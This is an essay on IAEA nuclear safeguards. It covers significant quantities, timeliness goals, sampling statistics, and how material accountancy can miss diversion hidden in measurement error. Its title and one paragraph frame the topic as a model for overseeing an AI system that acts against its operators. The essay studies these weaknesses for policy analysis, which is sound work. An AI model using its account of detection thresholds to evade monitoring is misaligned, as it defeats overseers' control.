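# State intent and material diversion as the premise of IAEA safeguards, and what becomes of them if the hazard is an AI system

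## What are IAEA safeguards, and whom do they watch?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in Vienna in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that governments keep it peaceful. These checks are called safeguards. IAEA inspectors visit reactors, fuel factories and stores, compare the uranium and plutonium they find with the country's own records, put seals on containers and install cameras. They look for signs of diversion, the removal of nuclear material from declared peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has accepted these inspections under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

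IAEA safeguards exist to detect a government diverting its own nuclear material and lying about it. Protecting that material from thieves is the job of guards and police.

### Uranium, plutonium and the hard part of making a bomb

A nuclear explosive needs a material that can sustain an extremely fast chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Mined uranium is almost entirely the isotope uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb depends on, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium containing a few per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want 90 per cent or more, and the same kind of plant can produce both. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until someone dissolves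 the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, and a capable state can work out the engineering, but the material is harder to get. Producing a few kilograms of plutonium, or some tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, takes a large industrial plant and usually years of work, unless the state already has a civil nuclear industry to take the material from. Governments saw early on how sensitive this step was. When the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France declassified most of their nuclear technology in 1955, they kept enrichment secret, according to a booklet on the aims and limits of safeguards (IAEA, 1983). Secrecy only slowed the spread of the technology. By 1983 ten or more countries had acquired enrichment technology, and the agency thought that twenty to twenty-five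 could reprocess spent fuel.

Nuclear material is also easier to count than other dangerous things. Inspectors can detect it and measure it accurately, which the IAEA contrasted with conventional explosives, poison gases and bacteria. In the early years it was scarce and expensive, and only a few countries had any. These circumstances helped make a system of bookkeeping for bomb material feasible.

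### From the 1957 Statute to the 1971 model agreement

The word "safeguards" in this sense goes back to 15 November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada warned against spreading practical knowledge of atomic energy before anyone had devised safeguards acceptable to all nations. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, went much further than inspection. It would have had an international authority own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity in the world. The plan failed, and for some years the nuclear powers relied on secrecy instead.

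In 1954 the United States began allowing nuclear exports under conditions. Its supply agreements gave it the right to examine the design of a customer's plant, demand reports and send inspectors. These rights were new, because agreements between states had until then rested chiefly on the good faith of the parties.

The IAEA's Statute, in force from 29 July 1957, gave the new agency similar rights. Its founders expected it to become a major supplier or broker of nuclear material and to apply safeguards to whatever it supplied, but that role never developed. Nearly all safeguards since then have rested on another part of the same article of the Statute, which lets the agency apply them to an arrangement when the parties request it, or to a state's own activities when that state requests it. Formally, a government is inspected because it has asked to be, even if a supplier or a treaty has left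 it little choice.

Safeguards developed slowly. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway, under rules that covered only small reactors. The Board of Governors, the agency's executive body of member states, extended the rules to reactors of all sizes in 1965 and later to reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants. But the rules applied to particular items, such as one reactor or one shipment of fuel, so a country could run a second reactor that inspectors never saw.

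The NPT was meant to close that gap. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III they must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

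The Board gave the job of writing the agreements to a Safeguards Committee, in which 53 states took part. The committee needed 82 sessions, and the Board approved the result on 20 April 1971. That text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known in the field by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It has been the basis for safeguards agreements under the NPT ever since.

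### What a state signs

Under paragraph 1 of the model agreement, the state agrees to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. Their "exclusive purpose" is to verify that none of the material goes to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

This promise is slightly roundabout. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* traces the negotiating history and finds that the IAEA's Director General first proposed a plain undertaking that nuclear material "shall not be diverted". The negotiators instead settled on an undertaking to accept checks, and left the duty not to divert in the background as the purpose of those checks. On their reading, a state that shuts inspectors out breaks its safeguards agreement, while a state that diverts material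 to weapons breaks the NPT.

Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up a national system to account for and control its nuclear material. The system must measure what each plant receives, ships and holds in stock. The IAEA verifies the system's findings and must make independent measurements, but paragraph 31 also requires it to make full use of the state's accounts and avoid unnecessary duplication. Other clauses also protect the state. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must get the state's consent to each inspector it designates. If the state objects to an inspector, the agency must offer another, and only repeated refusals go to the Board.

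Paragraph 28 sets out the objective of safeguards, which is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful use, whether for nuclear weapons, for other nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". A second aim is "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Because the objective covers unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to find out where missing material went.

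According to Bytchkov and Carlson, an early version of paragraph 28 also had a more modest aim, which was to measure material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between the stock expected from the records and the stock measured. The committee preferred "detection of diversion" because seals and cameras can give evidence of diversion too. The older idea survives in paragraph 30, under which the technical conclusion of an inspection is still a statement of the MUF in each accounting area, with its limits of accuracy. The prescribed result is therefore a quantity of material in kilograms, although the objective is to detect something a government might do.

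States sign one of three kinds of safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2022). A comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind described so far, covers all the nuclear material in a state without nuclear weapons. An item-specific agreement, which follows older rules from the 1960s, covers only the plants and materials that the parties list in it; India has one. The third kind, a voluntary offer agreement, is for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT does not oblige to accept inspections. Each of them offers some civil plants or material, and the IAEA may choose which of these to inspect.

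### The suspect keeps the books

A state that signs a comprehensive agreement declares its own material, runs the accounting system and admits the inspectors, but it is also the party that might be cheating. If the IAEA cannot verify that the state has not diverted material, paragraph 19 allows the Board to report it to the United Nations Security Council, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

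In Iran's case, one government filled both roles. Iran accepted inspection as an ordinary member of the NPT, and the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* entered into force on 15 May 1974. About three decades later, the Board reported Iran for non-compliance with that agreement. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counts six such cases up to the time of writing, all involving states that had signed their own safeguards agreements: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011).

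Safeguards treat a plant's operator as acting for the state, even though a utility or fuel company may have no interest in a bomb. When IAEA analysts plan inspections at a plant, they consider every plausible way of removing a significant amount of material, including, as Bytchkov and Carlson describe it, the methods the operator might use to hide the loss. A false entry in the plant's ledger and a false report from the government therefore belong to the same scenario. This is not explicit in the model agreement, but it is hard to see how the agreement could work otherwise, since a government intent on diversion could order the operator to falsify the records.

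An honest state is responsible for using its own guards and locks to stop employees from stealing nuclear material. In 1983 the IAEA distinguished national protection systems, which are meant to prevent theft and terrorism, from international safeguards, which are intended "chiefly to verify that governments are not acquiring nuclear weapons".

Safeguards do not require evidence against a particular government. In a more technical booklet on inspections, the IAEA (1985) adopted the general working hypothesis that a "low but non-zero" risk of diversion exists in all countries. It compared this with airport security, where staff assume that any bag might contain a prohibited item without suspecting the passenger who carries it. The comparison fits the even-handedness of safeguards but fits the accounting less well, because states report on their own nuclear material, whereas passengers do not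 screen their own bags.

Jennekens (1988), who was in charge of the agency's inspections, listed in *IAEA safeguards* the assumptions that several governments regarded as an affront to their honesty: that a state might try to divert safeguarded material, that it might have secret plants, and that two states might secretly agree to divert material together. Many safeguards experts answered that nobody could take a clean result seriously unless inspectors had considered such possibilities.

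### Assurance or alarm?

The hurt feelings came from a disagreement, older than the NPT, about what safeguards are for. One camp holds that they exist to provide assurance. In this view, states join because they intend to comply, and inspection lets them prove it to their neighbours. The IAEA leaned this way in 1985 when it remarked that states do not conclude safeguards agreements "to deter themselves". It also gave the best argument for the view, that distrust between states can itself motivate them to acquire nuclear weapons. A clean report from a neutral body removes some of that distrust. Jennekens reports that people in this camp liked to cite paragraph 7 and compare the IAEA with an external auditor, who confirms after the fact that a company's accounts are in order.

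The other camp starts from paragraph 28 and sees safeguards as an alarm. In its view, most states will never cheat, but safeguards exist to detect the one that does, early enough for others to react. An auditor's slow confirmation could come too late to be useful.

Jennekens thought the choice of purpose made little practical difference, because both purposes call for much the same inspections. He favoured assurance, and expected rigorous verification to supply any necessary deterrence too, at no extra cost. But he also warned that relying too heavily on the states' own accounting would destroy the agency's credibility, which concedes a lot to the other camp. The IAEA's 1985 booklet contains a similar concession, that a finding of compliance is credible only if inspectors would probably have detected a violation. If that is right, safeguards can assure other countries only if they are good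 at detecting violations.

Iraq's case makes it hard to take the assurance at face value. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear research centre in June 1981, the IAEA wrote that Iraq had been abiding by its safeguards obligations, and that the inspections planned for the centre's main reactor would have been "more than adequate" to detect any attempted diversion. It may have been right about the reactor, but in 1991 Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light, and the Board found the country in non-compliance. The agency's later statements are more guarded. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA gives both purposes of safeguards, assurance to the international community and deterrence through the risk of early detection, and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

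On either reading, safeguards are designed for a suspect with a government that can sign an agreement and keep accounts, borders that inspectors can cross with its permission, and something to lose if they catch it cheating. An AI system that acted against the people who run it would have signed no agreement and would keep no accounts for inspectors to check. Which parts of this design would still work if the party being watched is neither a state nor a person?

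## How much material matters, and how soon must a loss be found?

The diplomats who drafted the model agreement never defined "significant" and "timely", the two words in paragraph 28 that matter most to an inspector. Inspectors need them expressed in kilograms and days to decide how many fuel rods to measure and when to measure them again. The IAEA put the question to a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), which submitted its figures in 1977 after several years of work (Cochran, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, 2005). The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, and most are still in use. In its 1983 booklet, it admitted that the figures could not be derived from physics alone and were partly a matter of policy.

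### Eight kilograms of plutonium

A significant quantity (SQ) is roughly the material for one bomb. Its official definition is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figures go back to a 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons, which the IAEA cites for the estimate that a single bomb takes 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of uranium-233, an isotope that reactors make from thorium.

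The agency kept these weights but applied them more widely. The original 8 kg referred to plutonium consisting almost entirely of the isotope that weapon designers prefer, and the 25 kg to uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent. For safeguards, nearly all plutonium counts, and so does all uranium from 20 per cent upwards. These are the values in the IAEA's 2022 glossary:

| Material | One SQ |
|---|---|
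| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium (what an enrichment plant leaves over) | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The first three rows are direct-use materials, which can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or time in a reactor. The others are indirect-use.

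All the values include an allowance for material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in chemical conversion and manufacture. The IAEA does not say how large the allowance is. If a bomb needs the 6.1 kg of plutonium used in the Nagasaki bomb, about a quarter of the 8 kg is for losses. An SQ is larger than a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction.

The official allowance of 10 tonnes for natural uranium looks generous, because it is close to what a wasteful enrichment plant would need to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Cochran calculates that making this much takes about 11 tonnes if the plant leaves 0.5 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, but about 5 tonnes if it leaves 0.25 per cent.

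The agency's detection goal can be smaller or larger than one SQ, depending on the facility. In 1983 it described inspections at research reactors that would detect a single missing fuel assembly, containing at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. At a few large plants handling low-enriched uranium, measurement error had forced it to accept a goal of up to five SQs. It argued that this was tolerable because a state would still have to enrich the diverted uranium or irradiate it in a reactor, and inspectors might detect that step.

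### Counting Iran's uranium

News reports usually use SQs to convey the size of a uranium stock. The IAEA estimated that before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's stock included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs of 25 kg each. Reuters (2025), in *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*, reported that by an IAEA yardstick the stock was enough for 10 bombs, if Iran enriched it further.

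Most of the gap between 10.6 and 10 comes from rounding down to whole bombs. Some batches may also be below 60 per cent, since the material is described as enriched "up to" that level. Enriching the uranium further, to about 90 per cent, also leaves some uranium-235 in the waste, and the division doesn't include this loss. Ten SQs account for 250 kg of the 265, so the figure of ten still holds as long as no more than about 15 kg stays in the waste.

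The 440.9 kg must be the weight of the uranium alone, although Iran held it as uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into centrifuges. If the figure included the fluorine, the answer would be about seven.

The same arithmetic has an odd threshold at 20 per cent enrichment. Cochran points out that 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent counts as one SQ, because it contains 75 kg of uranium-235 and is officially classed as indirect-use material. Enriched further, it would yield nearly three SQs of weapon-grade uranium.

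### Ten days or one month

To decide what "timely" means, SAGSI began with conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built all the plants it needs, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and finished and tested every non-nuclear component. They leave out the time for moving the material and assembling the weapon.

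In the 2001 edition of its glossary the IAEA listed the timeliness detection goals, the longest it aims to let pass before it would detect the diversion of one SQ. Side by side, the two sets of figures look like this:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
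| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For an alarm to prevent a bomb, it has to leave governments time to act on it:

time to detect + time to respond < conversion time

None of the four rows passes this test. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have the parts ready by day ten, but the inspectors might not return until day thirty. For spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, detection can take as long as the longest estimated conversion time, leaving no time to respond.

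According to *The Present Status of IAEA Safeguards on Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, a 1980 article in the agency's bulletin, SAGSI had recommended a looser rule, that detection time match conversion time only in order of magnitude. In the 1983 booklet, this meant a factor of one to three. Three times ten days is a month, which may be the source of the first goal in the table. In 1983, however, the agency was still aiming at two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

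Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, presented his criticism at a Nonproliferation Policy Education Center conference in London in October 2005. He did not dispute the conversion time for metal. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos took nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. But he called the one-month goal "puzzling" because it is longer than the conversion time and still too short for diplomacy. Ten days would hardly be enough for IAEA staff to write their report and the Board to pass it to the Security Council.

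He thought the other goals were too slow as well. A state with a reprocessing plant already has separated plutonium, so the months allowed for spent fuel are irrelevant. A state with a secret centrifuge plant could start from ordinary reactor fuel, which is already enriched to 4 per cent, and avoid more than 80 per cent of the enrichment work. He estimated that conversion would then take weeks to months.

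The IAEA explained in 1983 that to take a full inventory, the operator has to stop the process and clean out the equipment, which often takes longer than seven to ten days. A plant that did this every ten days would have no time left to produce anything, and most operators would not accept more than one or two inventories a year. Seals, cameras and partial inventories have to cover the time between full inventories.

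The agency also argued that short deadlines help only against an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole SQ or more at once. It thought this unlikely because the state would know that the next inventory would expose it, and could instead legally remove its material from NPT safeguards by leaving the treaty on three months' notice. A state that took a little at a time would need so long to collect one SQ that a few weeks' delay in detection would hardly matter.

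The point about inventories is hard to rebut, but the argument about abrupt diversion is weaker, because a state that expects to have a bomb before anyone can react may not care about the next inventory. The IAEA itself expected more countries to become capable of abrupt diversion.

Cochran proposed forbidding states without nuclear weapons to hold an SQ of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or to run enrichment plants or any sizeable reprocessing plant. He did not believe that more frequent inspections could solve the problem. His proposal follows from the inequality, because no practicable inspection schedule satisfies it for these materials. But the ban would conflict with Article IV of the NPT, which recognises every member's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

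### 134 checks in a thousand

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so the IAEA also has to choose a detection probability, the chance that an inspection would reveal a diversion of a given size. Around 1980 it aimed for 90 to 95 per cent. It planned its samples to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent, and relied on follow-up checks to clear up innocent discrepancies.

Suppose a store contains N items, and a state has emptied d of them, just enough to make up one SQ. An inspector picks n items at random. Each emptied item escapes the draw with a chance of 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^d. If β is the chance of missing the diversion that the agency is willing to accept, the number of items to check is

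n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If a store holds 1,000 cans with 0.5 kg of plutonium in each, one significant quantity (SQ), 8 kg, is the contents of 16 cans. For a 90 per cent probability of detecting the loss of one SQ, the probability of missing it, β, is 0.1. The sixteenth root of 0.1 is about 0.866, and subtracting that from 1 gives the fraction of cans the inspector has to check, which is about 134 cans. Raising the detection probability to 95 per cent requires checking about 171.

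The formula assumes that the inspector's instrument always detects a tampered can. The state could make tampering harder to detect by taking half the plutonium from each of 32 cans. The inspector would then need only about 69 checks for the same chance of picking one of them, but the instrument would have to distinguish a half-empty can from a full one. The IAEA's sampling plans therefore combine two or three methods, with quick measurements on many items and precise ones on a few.

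Cameras and seals further raise the chance of detecting a loss, but nobody knows by how much. The agency wrote in 1983 that it had no satisfactory method for calculating their contribution and so could not give an overall detection probability for a plant that relied on them as well as on accounting.

### Is 8 kg too much?

In 1994 Cochran and a colleague, Christopher Paine, asked the IAEA to cut its SQs for direct-use material about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. On that scale Iran's 440.9 kg would count as 88 SQs. They set out their case in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (1995), estimating that the Nagasaki design would still explode with the force of 1,000 tons of TNT if it used 3 kg of plutonium instead of 6.1. The United States had tested devices of about that power in 1951, with only 1 to 2 kg.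 They argued that much of the relevant knowledge had since become public, and that countries like Japan and Germany could hardly be considered technically backward.

They also cited American rules, which require the strictest protection for as little as 2 kg of plutonium. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because those rules mainly address theft, and the IAEA agrees that smaller amounts matter for theft.

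A better argument was that a state could take material from several plants at once. If inspectors at each plant are looking for the loss of a whole bomb's worth, the state could collect that much while every plant passes inspection. Cochran and Paine concluded that the threshold should be well below the amount in a single weapon. The IAEA had considered this scheme in 1983 and called it very hypothetical, because so many operators and their staff would have to conspire. It wrote that guarding against the scheme would require inspections that no government would accept.

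In the IAEA's first response, its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, and the members preferred the higher figures partly because of the cost. Inspections then cost $68 million a year, and he thought lower thresholds could easily double that.

If one SQ were 1 kg, the state in the example would need to empty only two of the 1,000 cans. By the sampling formula, the inspector would then have to check about 684 cans instead of 134 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

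Bruno Pellaud, the head of the safeguards department, replied more formally in a letter that Cochran and Paine reprinted. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly, weighing the physics, the availability of weapons technology and the cost, and each time had found insufficient reason to change them. He added that an SQ is not a sharp threshold, because inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size. That is true, but the chance falls quickly as the amount gets smaller. The 134 checks that give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg give 68 per cent for 4 kg and only 25 per cent for 1 kg.

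Other specialists were divided. Richard Garwin, a physicist and longtime adviser to the American government on nuclear weapons, wanted the plutonium figure lowered to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, thought announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake" because it was not clear that terrorists could build such efficient bombs. His objection has little bearing on IAEA safeguards, which are meant to monitor governments.

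The critics seem to have won the argument about the physics, if only because the IAEA's spokesman agreed with them. By then the American government also allowed its experts to say that 4 kg of plutonium was enough for a weapon, so it is difficult to see how 8 kg can be right by the agency's own definition. The IAEA kept the old values, and the remaining defence of them is mainly financial, along with member states' reluctance to accept more inspection.

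### Different targets for different states

The IAEA has been more flexible about the other two numbers, time and probability. Between 1988 and 1995 it wrote uniform criteria for each type of plant, on the premise that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a bomb. By 2001 it allowed longer timeliness goals for states where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

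The IAEA now plans for each state as a whole. The *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explained this approach to uneasy member governments. IAEA analysts work out the technically plausible ways a particular state could acquire one SQ in metal form, and how much time there would be to detect each step. They then set targets, such as a given probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period. The SQ is the same for every state. By the end of 2019, the IAEA had drawn up such plans for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements (IAEA, 2020).

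The number of checks needed depends heavily on the target probability of detection. The glossary lists 90, 50 and 20 per cent as common levels for random checks. For the 1,000 cans of plutonium, these require about 134, 42 and 14 checks respectively.

Outsiders have found it hard to follow how this has affected the old goals. Larrimore (2012), in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, proposed ways to include timely detection in the new plans, so that it would cover secret nuclear activities as well as diversion. In a 2017 paper for the Washington think tank FDD, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department, wrote that the agency's guidelines still required minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but that its annual safeguards report no longer showed whether inspectors had met them.

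## How does nuclear material accountancy work, and what can it miss?

Targets for quantity, time and probability are useful only if inspectors can tell when material is missing. Their main tool is nuclear material accountancy, in which a plant's operator takes stock of the material by weight and the IAEA checks the operator's work.

### One year in the ledger

The operator divides the plant into material balance areas. An area can be a whole reactor or one section of a factory, as long as the operator can measure everything that crosses its boundary and take stock of everything inside. The state supplies the design of the plant, and the IAEA uses it to decide where the boundaries and measuring points should be. A state can ask for a separate area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

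The accounting period starts with a physical inventory, in which the operator measures the nuclear material in the area and estimates whatever it cannot measure. The operator then records every receipt and shipment in a ledger, along with smaller changes such as plutonium formed in a reactor, plutonium lost to decay in storage, and material removed with the waste. The ledger shows how much material should be there at any time.

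About a year later the operator takes another inventory and compares it with the ledger. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In this formula, receipts and shipments include the smaller gains and losses. If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and holds 130 kg at the end, the MUF is 20 kg. A negative MUF means the operator has found more material than the ledger shows.

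The state reports the inventory, the changes and the resulting balance to the IAEA. Inspectors come during or soon after the stocktake and compare the ledger with shipping documents, laboratory results and operating records. They then pick items at random to measure. They can weigh an item and count the neutrons or gamma rays it emits, or send a small sample to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

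These measurements can expose falsified records. If a state empties some cans but leaves their full weight in the records, the inspectors' figures should be lower than the operator's. But the state could also take material without falsifying its records, hoping that the shortfall will pass for measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". To catch a state that combines both methods, the agency recalculates the MUF using its inspectors' figures. Where they have measured nothing, it has to use the operator's. A state could also shrink the MUF by overstating an entry that nobody verifies, such as the plutonium discarded as waste.

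### Counting fuel and weighing powder

In most reactors and fuel stores the material stays in separate, identifiable units, so accountancy is mainly counting. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and any other figure means something is wrong, if only a clerical mistake. Inspectors still have to check that the units are genuine. Spent fuel in a storage pool gives off a blue glow, which lets inspectors with a special viewer tell it from a dummy. Another instrument can detect a single missing rod inside a fuel assembly.

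Enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and fuel factories handle gases, liquids and powders, which can't be counted as separate items. In a reprocessing plant, the operator dissolves the spent fuel, measures the volume of solution in a tank and analyses a sample. In one method, the laboratory adds a known amount of a plutonium isotope that is rare or absent in the sample and calculates the total plutonium in the sample from the isotope proportions. Volume measurement, sampling and instrument calibration can each introduce small errors.

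Some material also stays in the equipment. Powder collects in filters and around the machinery, and a little metal coats the inside of the pipes. Operators estimate this hold-up with models, which are less accurate than ordinary measurements, and they may recover part of it only when they dismantle the plant. Such a plant's MUF is therefore almost never zero, even if everyone is honest.

### How much can disappear before the alarm goes off?

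To judge whether a MUF of 20 kg is suspicious, the IAEA must know how much the figure would vary through measurement error alone. It calculates this variation as a standard deviation, σ, by combining the errors of all the measurements in the balance. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95 per cent of MUFs lie within two σ of zero.

The agency then needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering it catches more diversions but also causes more false alarms. With the threshold at 1.645σ, a plant with no missing material sets off an alarm in 5 per cent of its balances. A loss of 1.645σ would be detected only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to reduce the MUF as to increase it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be 3.29σ, twice the threshold.

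Consider a reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about as much as Japan planned for its plant at Rokkasho. If σ is 1 per cent of that amount, or 80 kg, the threshold is 132 kg, and an annual balance gives these chances of an alarm:

| Plutonium taken during the year | Significant quantities (SQs) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
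| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

A state that took enough plutonium for a bomb would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 to 6 per cent.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came to almost the same result in 1990. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Miller put the smallest detectable loss at Rokkasho at 246 kg, or more than 30 SQs. Miller also assumed an error of 1 per cent, so his figure implies that the plant would handle about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year. He warned that some plutonium leaves with the metal tubes that held the fuel, where instruments cannot measure it accurately.

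The 1 per cent figure comes from a list that the IAEA drew up in the 1970s from operating experience and still prints in its 2022 glossary. The list gives 0.2 per cent for enrichment plants, 0.3 per cent for uranium fuel factories and 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel factories, but 4 per cent for scrap stores and 25 per cent for waste stores. Detecting the loss of one SQ in the example would require a σ of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the year's plutonium. The lowest value on the list is more than six times that percentage.

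The size of the plant causes most of the difficulty. Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, separated only 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, according to *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. With an error of 1 per cent, the detectable loss at Tokai would have been 8.5 kg, close to one SQ. But CNIC noted that annual MUFs below one SQ can add up to more than one SQ over several years.

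Rokkasho's error might be somewhat lower than the official 1 per cent. In 2006 Shirley Johnson, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards project there, considered an error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent, which by the formula above would make the detectable loss between 184 and 211 kg. She acknowledged that the system would still fall far short of its goal. Her percentages are weak evidence of what the plant can achieve, because she assumed them before it began commercial operation.

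Accepting more false alarms would hardly improve detection. Lyman argued that the public had accepted sensitive airport screening after the attacks of September 2001 and should accept more false alarms over plutonium too. But if the threshold in the example were zero, half of all honest balances would set off an alarm, and the loss of one SQ would still do so only 54 per cent of the time. False alarms also interrupt production. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that operators who get too many may ignore them or switch off the detection system.

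For a time, the IAEA judged its accountancy at such plants against the loss it could realistically detect, instead of against one SQ. The term for this looser standard disappeared from its inspection criteria in 1991, but the change did not make the measurements more accurate. Some people saw it as a tightening of the rules, while Lyman suspected that it might serve to conceal the "embarrassingly poor capabilities" of accountancy.

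### Closing the books every week

The one-month goal for separated plutonium applies to abrupt diversion. If a state takes a little at a time, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion within a year of its start.

More frequent balances help against abrupt diversion because less plutonium passes through the plant between them, which reduces the total error. If the plant in the example runs for 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg a week. One per cent of that is 1.6 kg, which lowers the detectable loss to 5.3 kg, less than one SQ.

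Fifty balances a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would produce two or three false alarms a year on average. If the agency raised the threshold until the chance of any false alarm during the year was 5 per cent, the detectable loss would be 7.6 kg, still just under one SQ. Miller also concluded that weekly inventories would be enough to detect the abrupt loss of one SQ.

But no operator could stop production every week for a full inventory. Near-real-time accountancy is designed to work while the plant is running. The operator measures or estimates the contents of each piece of equipment, calculates the uncertainty of each figure, and gives the IAEA the data almost as soon as they are available. The agency can then draw up a balance without waiting for the annual clean-out.

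*An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system* (Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues, 1981) reported that in initial studies at Tokai, near-real-time accountancy looked able to meet the IAEA's goals for both quantity and time. The study then moved on to field tests. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014) describes the method's use at a Japanese site with four large plants that handle plutonium or mixed fuel, where ordinary accountancy would not have given high confidence of timely detection.

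Near-real-time accountancy depends on how well instruments can measure plutonium inside working equipment. Kuperman and colleagues report that one system at Rokkasho for measuring fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium had a total uncertainty of 6 per cent. If that is a standard deviation, measuring 40 kg of plutonium adds an error of 2.4 kg, which alone would put the smallest detectable loss at about one significant quantity (SQ). Staff also have to act on the data. The operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, described its near-real-time system in 2001 as fully operational, but a few years later a leak there went unnoticed for eight months.

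Gradual diversion is harder to detect. A state that took 160 grams a week would have one SQ after 50 weeks, and each removal would be only a tenth of the weekly σ. The IAEA therefore adds up the MUFs of successive periods and looks for a trend. This works better when measurement errors are random, because random errors partly cancel out. If the weekly errors in the example were all random, σ for the year would be about 11 kg and the detectable loss 37 kg. A badly calibrated instrument produces a systematic error, which pushes every balance in the same direction. If all the errors were systematic, σ for the year would be 80 kg again, and the state could take 263 kg before the chance of detection reached 95 per cent.

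Cochran estimated that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert one SQ in about a month without being detected. With annual balances, a single month's diversion would very likely go undetected. But a state that continued at that rate for a year would take 96 kg and, by the statistics of the example, run about a one-in-three risk of setting off the alarm.

### Seals, cameras and blueprints

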